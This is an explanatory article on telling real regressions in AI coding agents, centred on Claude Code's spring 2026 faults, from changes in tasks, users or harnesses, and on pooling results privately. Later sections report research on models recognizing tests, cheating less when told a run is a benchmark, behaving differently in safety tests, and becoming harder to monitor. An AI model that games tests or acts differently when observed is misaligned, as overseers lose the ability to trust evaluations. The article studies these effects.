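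From March 26 to April 10, a bug in Claude Code repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that users resumed after an hour's break. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, to make resuming a session cheaper, but the bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored input, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

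Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so from April 16 to 20 Anthropic included a line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt edits, this line made the model's code worse.

Adaptive thinking is not on the list. Agent Hypervisor suggests that the missing reasoning Cherny saw may have been the March 26 bug. That is possible, and the postmortem doesn't settle it, but deleting old reasoning doesn't in itself stop a model from producing new reasoning.

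### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the problem

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. The overlapping serving faults of September 2025 had caused similar confusion.

The reasoning bug was particularly hard to find. It got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Automated evaluations usually run each task from start to finish, so they would not trigger it, but a programmer who returned to a session after a long break would. Many employees were also using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An experiment that ran only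 inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even on the public build. After engineers began looking for the cause, they took more than a week to confirm it.

Frozen canary tasks would have missed the same problem. If the accounting team's agent works through all 40 invoice cases without a break, it will pass every Monday, even while a colleague who returns to a half-finished reconciliation after a meeting gets worse results. A team whose real work includes long pauses should include a pause in some of its test cases.

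Anthropic tested the brevity instruction for several weeks before releasing it, and none of the evaluations it ran showed a loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or the margin of error, so a 3% drop in one model could be chance, but a drop in both makes that less likely.

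A customer could hardly have detected a loss that small. If 3% means three percentage points, and a fifth of results flip between periods, a customer would need about 1,740 runs before the change and 1,740 after to detect it. With 40 cases, they would have to run each one about 44 times in each period.

Anthropic promised several changes:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build.
- Every edit to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with tests of what each line does.
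- Changes that might trade intelligence for something else will get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- The company's automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 that context and showed it the faulty change, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

These measures address the brevity instruction most directly. They would help with the reasoning bug only if the employees on the public build also leave sessions idle, or if someone writes a test for idle sessions. Vanik had asked for a count of thinking tokens with every reply, which would let customers monitor the amount of reasoning themselves. The postmortem does not mention this.

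### How long each step took

The table gives the number of days from each change to the later events.

| Change | First complaints | Published audit | Fix | Postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower effort, March 4 | About 4 | 29 | 34 (49 for Pro and Max) | 50 |
| Lost reasoning, March 26 | Date unknown | 7 | 15 | 28 |
| Brevity instruction, April 16 | Date unknown | Audit came 14 days earlier | 4 | 7 |

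The first figure is based on March 8, the date the audit gives for independent reports of a decline. It is consistent with Anthropic's statement that complaints began soon after the change. For the two later changes, nobody can separate new complaints from those already circulating.

The audit appeared 25 days after people started to complain, so it failed the test this proposal has to pass, which is to give warning before complaints do. It did add detail that Anthropic found hard to dismiss. Anthropic restored high effort for some customers five days after Laurenzo posted the audit and one day after Cherny defended medium effort as the best setting for most users. The timing suggests that the audit mattered, although Anthropic credits feedback from customers in general. Anthropic also says that users who sent reports from inside the program or posted reproducible examples ultimately made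 it possible to find and fix the problems.

The brevity instruction had the shortest delay, and Anthropic found it through its own evaluations. But engineers ran those evaluations only because complaints about the earlier changes had led to an investigation.

### When the logs could have given a warning

Vanik analyzed the logs after the damage was obvious. A weekly check would have shown these reads per edit:

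| Week starting | Reads per edit | Week starting | Reads per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | March 2 | 2.5 |
| February 2 | 6.3 | March 9 | 2.2 |
| February 9 | 5.2 | March 16 | 1.7 |
| February 16 | 2.8 | March 23 | 2.0 |
| February 23 | 3.2 | March 30 | 1.6 |

On Monday, February 23, Vanik could have seen that the ratio had roughly halved since the start of the month. That was 38 days before Laurenzo posted the audit, and most of the fall that made the audit famous had already happened. It was also nine days before the first of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem, so none of them can explain the fall up to that point. The new model, adaptive thinking and a different mix of work all remain possible causes.

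An alarm on that date would probably not have been justified. The ratio fell by 71% between the first two weeks, both of which the audit labels good, and that is about as large as the 70% fall it treats as a collapse. However, the first week's figure covers only three days. If Vanik had used the first three weeks as a baseline, the average would have been 11.1 with a standard deviation of 9.3, and even the worst later week would have been only about one standard deviation below average.

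Vanik's account of February is also inconsistent. The introduction says the work had started to get worse, but an appendix describes the month's workflow as proven and productive. If the appendix is right, the drop in the ratio was either a warning two weeks ahead of trouble or a change that did little harm. The logs cannot show which, because they record how Claude worked and not whether each code change was good.

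After March 4, the logs are more consistent with the postmortem. Reads per edit fell only slightly when the default effort changed, as one would expect if Vanik had already set the effort by hand. In the last period, which falls mostly after the reasoning bug began, the interruption rate almost doubled and reversals became more common. Both changes are consistent with an agent that keeps losing its earlier reasoning. But by then Vanik had stopped running many sessions at once and was supervising Claude more closely, which would also lead to more interruptions.

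A coincidence of dates probably misled Vanik about the cause. Anthropic lowered the default effort on March 4 and began to hide thinking on March 5. Any damage from the first change would have appeared to follow the second, and only the second was directly visible in the logs. An audit can establish that something changed in a particular week, but separating the effects of two changes made that week requires a test that reverses one of them.

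A second log audit from the same spring shows that changes are easier to detect in a steadier signal. Sean Swanson, a Claude Code user, examined 119,866 requests to find out how long Anthropic kept stored input for reuse. According to Agent Hypervisor, every stored token had a one-hour limit for 33 days in a row. Five-minute limits returned on March 6, and two days later they covered more than 80% of new storage. Because the limit had been constant until then, a daily check could have caught the change on its first day. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jarred Sumner confirmed the date to Swanson but said the change was intentional and not a regression. Agent Hypervisor later attributed the change to the reasoning bug, which cannot be right because the bug came 20 days afterward.

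Vanik could have removed much of the uncertainty by rerunning about ten canary tasks every week from January. Each task would have consisted of restoring a project to its state on a past date and repeating the original request.

### Why public tests looked normal

On April 6, the day of Cherny's reply, MarginLab's daily tracker was showing nothing unusual, according to StanAngeloff, who commented in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that it was "reporting Nominal". *The Claude Code Nerf* repeated this a day later and took it as proof that benchmarks miss what users experience.

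The normal reading is less surprising than it seems. MarginLab always runs the latest release of Claude Code, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, so its tests would have used the lower default effort unless MarginLab set the effort itself. By April 6, that default had been in force for 33 days. With a monthly threshold of 2.3 points, the tracker had an 80% chance of flagging a true drop of about 3.3 points, if its baseline came from before March. It could easily have missed a smaller drop, which may well be what "slightly lower intelligence" meant. It also had little chance of catching the reasoning bug, because benchmark tasks don't normally sit idle for an hour. The brevity instruction could not have affected the reading because it did not exist yet.

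Another public test gave the opposite result, but it was probably a false alarm. On April 12, BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its AI hallucination benchmark. The software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Many people shared BridgeMind's claim because Claude Code really had become worse, but the comparison was not evidence of that.

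### Deleted logs

Other users could have checked Vanik's findings against their own work, but many no longer had the files. Claude Code stores its logs on the user's computer and deletes old ones automatically, after 20 days by default according to Vanik. On April 2, a user with that setting would have had no logs from before March 13, nine days after the effort change, and so no earlier period for comparison. Even a user who checked on March 8 would have had logs only back to February 16, by which time Vanik's ratio had already fallen. Automatic deletion can also hide a slow decline, because the oldest logs available for comparison keep getting more recent.

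Vanik had kept logs for longer than most, but Claude had deleted the January files, which held the bulk of Vanik's work, and only summary figures survived. Those files mattered most because Vanik regarded January as the normal month, and without them there was no way to tell how much the weekly ratios had varied. A fall to 2 would have been strong evidence of a change in Claude Code if January's ratios had all been close to 6, but weak evidence if they had ranged from 3 to 20.

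Vanik now recommends keeping logs for 365 days. 85 days would have been enough for someone who started looking on April 2 and wanted eight weeks of baseline before March 4. Full logs contain source code and other confidential material, so some employers won't want to keep them for a year. A program can instead save weekly counts of reads, edits and interruptions for each project, along with the model, Claude Code version and effort setting. These records would have preserved Vanik's January baseline for reads per edit. Searching January's work for the stop-hook phrases would still have required the original text, because Vanik thought of those phrases only in March.

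## Telling a changed model from a changed user, task or product

Ben Vanik was giving Claude Code more work in spring 2026 while its behavior was changing, which made the decline harder to explain. Anyone who scores live work faces the same difficulty. Suppose the invoice agent handles 90% of invoices correctly in September and October but only 78% in November and December. The model may have become worse, but other things also change over four months, and the two figures alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

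### Six other explanations

| What changed | Example for the invoice team | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | A new supplier sends phone photographs of its invoices | Score each type of invoice separately |
| More material to search (for programmers, a growing codebase) | The supplier file has grown from 300 names to 900, many of them similar | Run old invoices against the old and new files |
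| Altered prompts | A colleague adds "keep it short", and the agent leaves out order numbers | Compare dated copies of the instructions |
| Rising expectations | Accountants now reject reports that don't suggest a next step | Mark some old reports again, without labels |
| A harness update | The agent's new software reads only the first 20 pages of a file | Rerun the cases on the previous version |
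| A different mix of users | The colleague who handles foreign suppliers starts using the agent | Compare results person by person |

Good results can change both the tasks a model is given and the people who use it. An accounting team that trusts its agent will probably give it harder invoices and let more colleagues use it.

### How quickly people's requests change

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured changes in user prompts in WildChat, a public collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. In this study, known as LENS, they sorted the English requests into 12 successive periods, eight groups of users and nine places, then compared the sets with MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1. Random samples scored 0.96 on average,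 while sets from different periods scored 0.54. In the examples that Seegmiller and Preum read, later requests tended to be longer, with more exact instructions about format.

To see whether this affected the answers, they trained three small open models on one set of requests, such as those from the first few months. They then compared each model with another built from the same base model, whose training included requests like those in the test. Both models answered the same 100 requests, and GPT-4o picked the better answer. The study covered 192 such settings with 81 trained models.

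Its headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the share of these contests that the model with mismatched training lost, not a fall in performance. The mismatched model lost about 88% of contests across user groups and places and won 1% or 2%, but across time it lost 44% and won 37%. The comparison across time matters most for a weekly task.

LENS is good evidence that people's requests change within months, but much weaker evidence that the change hurts a fixed model, since it compared pairs of small models with different training. The amount of change also doesn't explain the losses well. User groups resembled one another slightly more than time periods did, yet the loss rate across user groups was twice as high, perhaps partly because the two models in a time comparison drew some of their training data from the same months. An invoice workflow probably changes less than public chat. Seegmiller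 and Preum noticed that the heaviest users often sent requests from a template, which suggests routine work.

OpenAI's replay study provides cleaner evidence from a larger model. When Williams and colleagues kept GPT-5.4 and the test environment the same and changed only the conversations, the rate of one kind of misbehavior varied by a factor of about 2.5. So a problem can become more than twice as common even if the model hasn't changed.

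### What people believe about their own results

Asking the accountants whether the agent has become worse is quick, but people are bad at judging such things. In a METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

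A constant error of this kind would cancel out when the team compared one month with another, but self-reports also change for reasons unrelated to the model. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers an Atlassian survey in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Models improved greatly over that year, so higher expectations or different respondents are more likely explanations than a general decline in the models. The wording of the question also matters. According to *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026), 349 technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

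METR began a second trial in August 2025, and its raw results suggested that AI saved programmers time, the opposite of the first trial's finding. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the original trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, although both error ranges include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these figures unreliable because programmers had started avoiding work without AI. Some declined to join, perhaps partly because pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most with those missing tasks, so the true gain was probably larger.

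The same habit could hide a regression in invoice matching. If the agent starts making mistakes on difficult invoices, the accountants may quietly do those by hand. The agent then receives only easy invoices, and its success rate rises even though it has got worse. The team should record which invoices people chose not to give the agent.

A fixed task prevents this kind of selection. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of working time to speed up the same program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An accounting team with access to two versions of its agent can do something similar by tossing a coin to decide which version handles each new invoice. Any lasting difference in results must then come from the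 versions, however hard that month's invoices are.

### Comparisons that separate the causes

Usually the old version has gone by the time anyone notices a problem, so the team has to find its comparison elsewhere.

The first check is the score on the 40 frozen cases. If live results fall while that score stays level, the invoices, the people or the marking have probably changed, although the model could also have a fault that affects something the frozen cases don't contain.

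For comparison, a second model from another provider can do the same tasks through the same harness. If both models do worse on frozen cases, the cause is probably something they share, such as the harness, a damaged copy of the supplier database or a stricter marker. If only the main agent does worse, its model or serving stack is more likely the cause.

A pinned version is a useful comparison when the agent normally uses an alias. If results get worse on the alias but not on the pinned version, the provider has probably moved the alias to a model that is weaker at this job. If results get worse on both, new weights are an unlikely explanation.

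When the model and the harness changed in the same week, the team can test all four combinations:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 80% | 79% |
| New harness | 71% | 70% |

In this invented example, changing the harness lowers the score by nine points with either model, and changing the model lowers it by only one. If the first three combinations had all scored about 80% and only the new model with the new harness had scored 70%, the drop would come from the combination. This can happen when a harness contains an instruction meant to restrain a wordy model, and a terser model follows it and gives answers that are too short.

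Running each case eight times in each combination (1,280 runs in all) would usually reveal a 5-point effect of the model or the harness. Showing that the drop occurs in only one combination takes about four times as many runs. The test also requires the old model and harness, so the team should keep a copy of each harness version and finish its comparisons before the provider retires the old model.

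### A difference-in-differences example

The second model can also process each week's live invoices, with its output going only to the marker. Suppose each agent handles 800 invoices in each two-month period:

| | September–October | November–December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's agent | 90% | 78% | −12 points |
| Second model | 86% | 81% | −5 points |

A method called difference in differences subtracts one change from the other:

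effect = (−12) − (−5) = −7 points.

The second model's five-point fall is an estimate of how much harder the invoices became. The other seven points are the estimated decline in the team's own agent.

The subtraction adds noise because it combines four measured rates instead of two. If the results are independent, the standard error is about 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the simple before-and-after change. The seven-point difference is 2.7 standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, since both models tend to fail on some of the same invoices.

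The method assumes that without a regression, both agents' success rates would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. The team can check whether the two rates rose and fell together in earlier months, but that doesn't guarantee they will respond alike to something new.

The assumption could fail because of the phone photographs. Suppose neither model has changed, but half the invoices in November and December are photographs from the new supplier. The team's agent gets 66% of the photographs right and still gets 90% of everything else right, for an overall rate of 78%. The second model gets 76% of the photographs and 86% of the rest right, or 81% overall. These overall rates match the table, even though neither model has regressed. The team's agent was always worse at photographs, but it had not been given any before.

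Scoring the photographed invoices separately would prevent the false alarm, because results on the other invoices haven't changed. But it wouldn't show whether the agent had recently become worse at reading photographs. Checking that would require running an older version of the agent on the same photographs.

The control can also change without notice if another company hosts it. An open-weight model run on the team's own computers with fixed software is less likely to do so, but it may be weaker than the team's agent, so new kinds of invoice may affect it differently.

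### Whether providers favor known tests

Some users suspect that providers could recognize a public test and give it better service than ordinary customers get. In the Hacker News discussion of MarginLab's January 2026 alert, one commenter suggested that Anthropic could send the tracker's prompts to an unaltered copy of the model. Another recalled that graphics card makers had tuned their software to recognize game benchmarks. Recognizing a test would not be technically hard, because MarginLab's tasks come from a public benchmark, and a tester who accepts free credits from a provider sends requests from an account the provider knows.

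The commenters offered no evidence that Anthropic had favored the tracker. The tracker's results are only slight evidence against the claim. A favored tracker should not have shown a fall, but chance may explain much of the fall it showed. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but that statement does not address whether it favored the tracker.

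Private test cases made from real invoices are much harder for a provider to recognize than published ones, which is another reason not to publish them. A team worried about being recognized could run half its repeats from a second account with no visible link to the first. A difference between the accounts could still have an innocent explanation, because providers test new versions on some customers before others. The test account should therefore be on the same plan and software version as the accountants' own accounts.

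### When a model recognizes a test

A model can also recognize a test with no help from its provider. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on the format, typically an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". Models also think about being tested without being asked to. In 29% of sessions where GPT-5.2 worked on SWE-bench problems, its reasoning referred to how its work would be overseen, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

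*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no ability to recognize tests to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that recognizing a test always shifts a model's score by the same amount. If it did, recognition would matter little to a regression test. The experiment used a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark.

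| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, cheating appears to fall by 46 points from one version to the next, compared with 23 points without it. These results come from a single task, and peralice calls them tentative. A frozen test that resembles a benchmark could similarly exaggerate an improvement in real work or hide a decline.

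The direction of the effect is hard to predict. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in safety tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for models that most often misidentified what a test was for. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little or nothing about how those choices changed. All this research concerns safety-related behavior. Recognizing a test probably has less effect on how well a model reads a blurred total, though it might make the model check its work more carefully.

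Users may also find it harder to tell what a model has noticed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release, partly to see whether another AI system could catch them misbehaving by reviewing their actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. The accounting team's agent may therefore have recognised a case as a test even if its reasoning never mentions one.

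Using realistic work avoids much of the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 classified replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests no more often than it did live ones. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators rarely have access to evidence from real use because the conversations are private. The accounting team does have access because the invoices are its own.

Freezing the cases could bring back some of the problem, because the copied setting may look artificial. An invoice from March may carry a date that conflicts with the computer's clock, or the copied database may return an error that the real one never would. The replayed ChatGPT conversations were also old, which is reassuring, but they seldom depended on the kind of files and tools that an invoice agent uses. Repetition itself should not bring the problem back, since an agent with memory switched off starts each run without any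 record of the last.

The team can measure the combined effect of these differences by saving copies of a sample of that week's live invoices each month and running them in the test setup the next day. The agent and the invoices are the same, so a consistent gap between the live and copied results means that the test setup affects the score. The team should repeat the check after every model update, because a new version may respond to the setup differently.

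### From an alarm to the probable layer

Each comparison below needs enough runs to detect the drop in question, so one normal Monday does not clear a suspect.

1. Rerun the failed cases the same day. If most of them pass, chance or a brief outage is the likely cause.

2. Check the marking. Have the accountants mark some old reports again without labels, or rescore the anchors if a model does the marking. If old work now gets lower marks, the standard has changed.

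3. Look for the team's own edits to the instructions, tools, settings and supplier file. Undo them one at a time and rerun the cases.

4. Compare frozen cases with live work. If only the live results fell, compare them within each type of invoice and for each user. A fall that disappears within types comes from a different mix of work. If one type still shows a fall and the frozen set lacks it, test that type on an older version of the agent.

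5. If the frozen score fell, run the second model on the same cases. If it fell too, inspect the copied files and database, then the harness.

6. If only the main agent fell, put the previous harness back. A recovery points to the harness update, or to its combination with the current model.

7. If the score stays low, send the cases through the product and the endpoint. A drop in the product alone suggests its system prompt, default settings or choice of model. If the endpoint fell as well, compare the alias with a pinned version. A drop in the alias alone suggests new weights, while a drop in both suggests the serving stack or a safety filter.

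## Combining results from many users without reading their work

An accounting team can rerun its frozen cases as often as it likes, but it cannot speed up its live work. Suppose a user gives an agent one job a week, and the job succeeds 60% of the time. If a change lowers that rate to 57%, detecting the drop reliably takes about 4,200 jobs before the change and 4,200 after it, or 81 years of weekly jobs on each side. If 4,200 users with similar jobs each contribute one result a week, the same comparison takes two weeks.

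Pooling results also makes isolated alarms easier to judge. If a thousand teams' CUSUM charts usually produce three false alarms a week, someone who can see all the charts can spot an unusual week with thirty alarms.

Adding users reduces only the noise that varies between users. At the end of a quarter, accountants everywhere may have harder invoices, and adding more accountants only makes the estimate of the resulting dip in performance more precise. Distinguishing that dip from a regression requires a difference-in-differences estimate with a comparison group, such as people who do the same kinds of job with another provider's model.

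### What a score can give away

The provider of a hosted model already receives the invoices when the agent runs. Pooling results raises the separate question of what the pool's operator, the provider's staff and readers of the published figures can learn.

A result can reveal private information even if it leaves out the user's documents. A report of "marine salvage claims, Rotterdam, Monday, failed" may point to one lawyer. A burst of reports about merger documents from one city could reveal that a client is about to buy a company. Regular reports from a hospital could show that it uses AI to write discharge letters, something it may not have told its patients. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) counts facts about small groups and organizations as leaks, even if they name nobody. Its examples include a local religious congregation and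 a company's unannounced product plans.

Readers can sometimes work out hidden small numbers from the ones shown. In one of Anthropic's examples, a table covers 100 conversations and lists 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium. The table omits the high-frustration category because it is too small, but readers can infer that it contains the one remaining conversation.

Detailed process signals carry more privacy risk than a single score. Some models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) reports that data on how heavily a text uses each expert can help an outsider infer whether the text belongs to a particular dataset. Distorting this data reduced the leak, but the settings that removed most of the leak also destroyed much of the useful information. A pool should therefore collect very few numbers from each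 user.

### One report, from device to dashboard

The following design is invented, but its parts resemble systems that companies already run or have proposed.

1. On Monday, a program on the accounting team's own computer marks the agent's 40 cases and finds 30 correct. The invoices and the agent's answers stay on that computer.

2. The program compares the score with the team's own baseline of 32 and records a bad week.

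3. It fills in a form with four fields: the type of task, the model name, the week, and "good" or "bad". The first two come from published lists. A free-text field would be more informative, but somebody would eventually type a client's name into it. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for AI on local devices, likewise keeps all query text, response text and user identifiers out of its measurements.

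4. The pool's server groups the form with others for the same task, model and week.

5. If the group is too small, the server leaves it out. Otherwise the dashboard shows the share of good weeks.

Each extra field makes the groups smaller. With 50 task types, 10 models, 5 harnesses and 3 company sizes, there are 7,500 possible groups, so 100,000 users would average 13 per group. Dropping the harness and company size raises the average to 200.

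Existing systems set very different minimum group sizes. Anthropic aims for at least 1,000 users per group, according to a company video that Willison quotes. In a study of how people use Gemini to make images, Google dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations.

Very different jobs can be compared if each task is measured against its own past results. A lawyer's agent might check 12 clauses in a lease, while a translator might count corrections per page. Their scores have no common scale, but both show whether this week was at least as good as usual, which counts as a good week. An unchanged invoice agent that averages 32 correct, with a standard deviation of two, has a good week about 60% of the time. The figure is above half because a score of exactly 32 counts as good.

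If every user's agent got worse by one standard deviation, which is 5 points for the invoice team, the share of good weeks would fall from 60% to about 23%. Two dozen users in each period would be enough to detect that drop in one week, whereas the team's own chart needs about eight Mondays. A much smaller fall, from 60% to 57%, could come from a tiny loss for everyone or from a fault that ruins the results of one user in 20.

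The comparison works only if each user's baseline was completed before the regression began. Someone who joins afterwards will treat the poor results as normal and report good weeks. The server should therefore count only users who completed their baseline before the period being checked.

### What each protection hides

The form still reveals the team's trade and that it had a bad week. Four protections can limit who learns this.

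| Protection | What it hides | Whom users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each user's answer, but not the exact total | The parties that could decrypt an answer by working together |
| Noise added on the device | The true answer, from everybody else | The software on their own device |
| Noise added centrally | One person's effect on the published figures | The operator, who sees every answer |
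| Sealed hardware | Answers during processing, from the operator | The chip maker and whoever checks the published code |

#### Secure aggregation

One version uses two servers. To report a good week, a device sends them two numbers that add up to 1. It picks one at random, such as 738, and sends it to the first server, then sends −737 to the second. In practice the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so neither number alone reveals the report. Each server publishes only the sum of the numbers it receives, and the two sums add up to the number of good weeks. If the servers' operators compare individual numbers, they can work out what each device reported.

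In Google's earlier systems, devices had to stay online for several rounds of messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a protocol in which each device sends its encrypted value just once. Small committees of other devices hold hints that allow only the total to be decrypted.

An exact total can still reveal a single participant's result. If the total is 2,520 before a particular firm joins and 2,521 afterwards, anyone who sees both numbers can tell that the firm had a good week. Preventing this requires adding random noise.

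#### Noise added on the device

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what others see. The standard definition, as Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, state it, compares two datasets that differ by one record. For any set of possible results,

Pr(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without it) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two datasets swapped. Here *δ* is a very small allowance for failure. When it is zero and ε is 1, one record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

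Randomized response applies this rule to a single answer. With ε = 1, the device sends the true answer with probability e / (1 + e), or 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise. A report of "bad" is then 2.7 times as likely from a user who had a bad week as from one who had a good week. An observer who thought there was a 40% chance that the user had a bad week would raise that only to 64% after seeing such a report.

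The server can still estimate the overall rate. If a share *p* of users had good weeks, the share who report one is

*q* = 0.269 + 0.462*p*.

A fall in *p* from 60% to 57% therefore shows up as a fall in *q* from 54.6% to 53.2%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.4 while the random variation stays about the same, so the server needs nearly five times as many users. These figures are for 80% power at the 5% level:

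| Noise on each device | Chance of a true answer | Users needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4,200 |
| ε = 2 | 88% | 7,400 |
| ε = 1 | 73% | 20,000 |
| ε = 0.5 | 62% | 72,000 |

This version protects only the good-or-bad answer. If the task type is sent in plain text, the salvage lawyer is still easy to identify, and adding noise to that field too would require even more users. Statisticians have also studied how to estimate when a change happened using only noisy reports, for example in *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection* (2026).

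#### Noise added centrally

If the server collects true answers and adds noise once, to the total, the noise has almost no effect on accuracy. One person can change the number of good weeks by at most one. For ε = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 users is enough to hide that change. In a group of 4,200, this is 0.03 percentage points, compared with an ordinary sampling error of 0.76 points. Detecting the same fall takes only about eight more users in each period than it would without noise.

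This advantage depends on trusting an operator who can see every answer. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how to remove the need for that trust by combining two of the protections. Each device adds too little noise to protect its answer alone, but secure aggregation reveals only the sum, which contains about as much noise as a trusted server would have added.

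#### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed to keep even the computer's owner from seeing inside. The chip can produce a signed fingerprint of the program it is running. In the system that Cheu and colleagues built at Google, a device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs in a trusted execution environment, releases the decryption key only to those programs. The programs' code and a log of approved versions are public, so outsiders can check that a program adds the promised noise before it releases anything.

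This design also allows better marking, because sealed hardware can run a language model on the full text of a long document, which a program on a phone or laptop may be too weak to judge. The hardware releases only noisy totals.

The system assumes that the chip maker does not collude with the operator. It also doesn't protect against side channels, such as clues from a program's timing or pattern of memory use, and researchers regularly find new ones. Gascón and Raykova therefore run secure aggregation inside sealed hardware, so that individual answers are still encrypted if an attacker gets past the hardware.

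### Clio and the Claude Code studies

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, groups real conversations with Claude by subject. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries and drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and another checks the descriptions for private information. Analyzing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

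Clio sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into the correct categories. Tamkin and colleagues also audited its privacy on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. But Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee, because it depends on models following instructions to leave out private information.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio by planting their own conversations among artificial medical chats. With Claude models and 1,000 chats, they recovered the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from what they already knew about the person. With 100,000 chats, they recovered the disease in only 2% of cases despite knowing more about each target, but every disease they named was correct. They left Clio's final check out of these tests, examined it separately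 and found it unreliable.

Anthropic commissioned its own audit from Imperial College London. Given two weeks and the published results of three outside studies, the auditors could not identify any user. Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical, partly because the company reveals a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know the details in advance. Their objection is stronger for a regression monitor that has to run the same question every week on a known schedule. Anthropic says it would revisit its assumptions if it supported research that follows users over time.

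Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether professional work succeeds. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and judged whether the user had achieved the goal. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

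When Anthropic compared experts with novices, it matched sessions by month, type of work, estimated value, subject and broad occupation. The same method could compare one month with the next, instead of measuring each user against an earlier baseline. Some adjustment like this is essential because the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months.

The period includes March 2026, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort and introduced the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. If the sessions were spread evenly, each month had about 57,000, enough to detect a drop of 0.8 percentage points from a success rate of 30%. Anthropic reports that success rates in coding sessions rose over the period, but it did not use the data to look for the spring decline. Looking for it would have been a good test of pooling, because the dates of the faults are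 now public.

METR, one of the three outside groups, compared models with one another but did not look for a decline in any one of them. It received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations held before and after a model release. Early results suggest that newer models save users more time.

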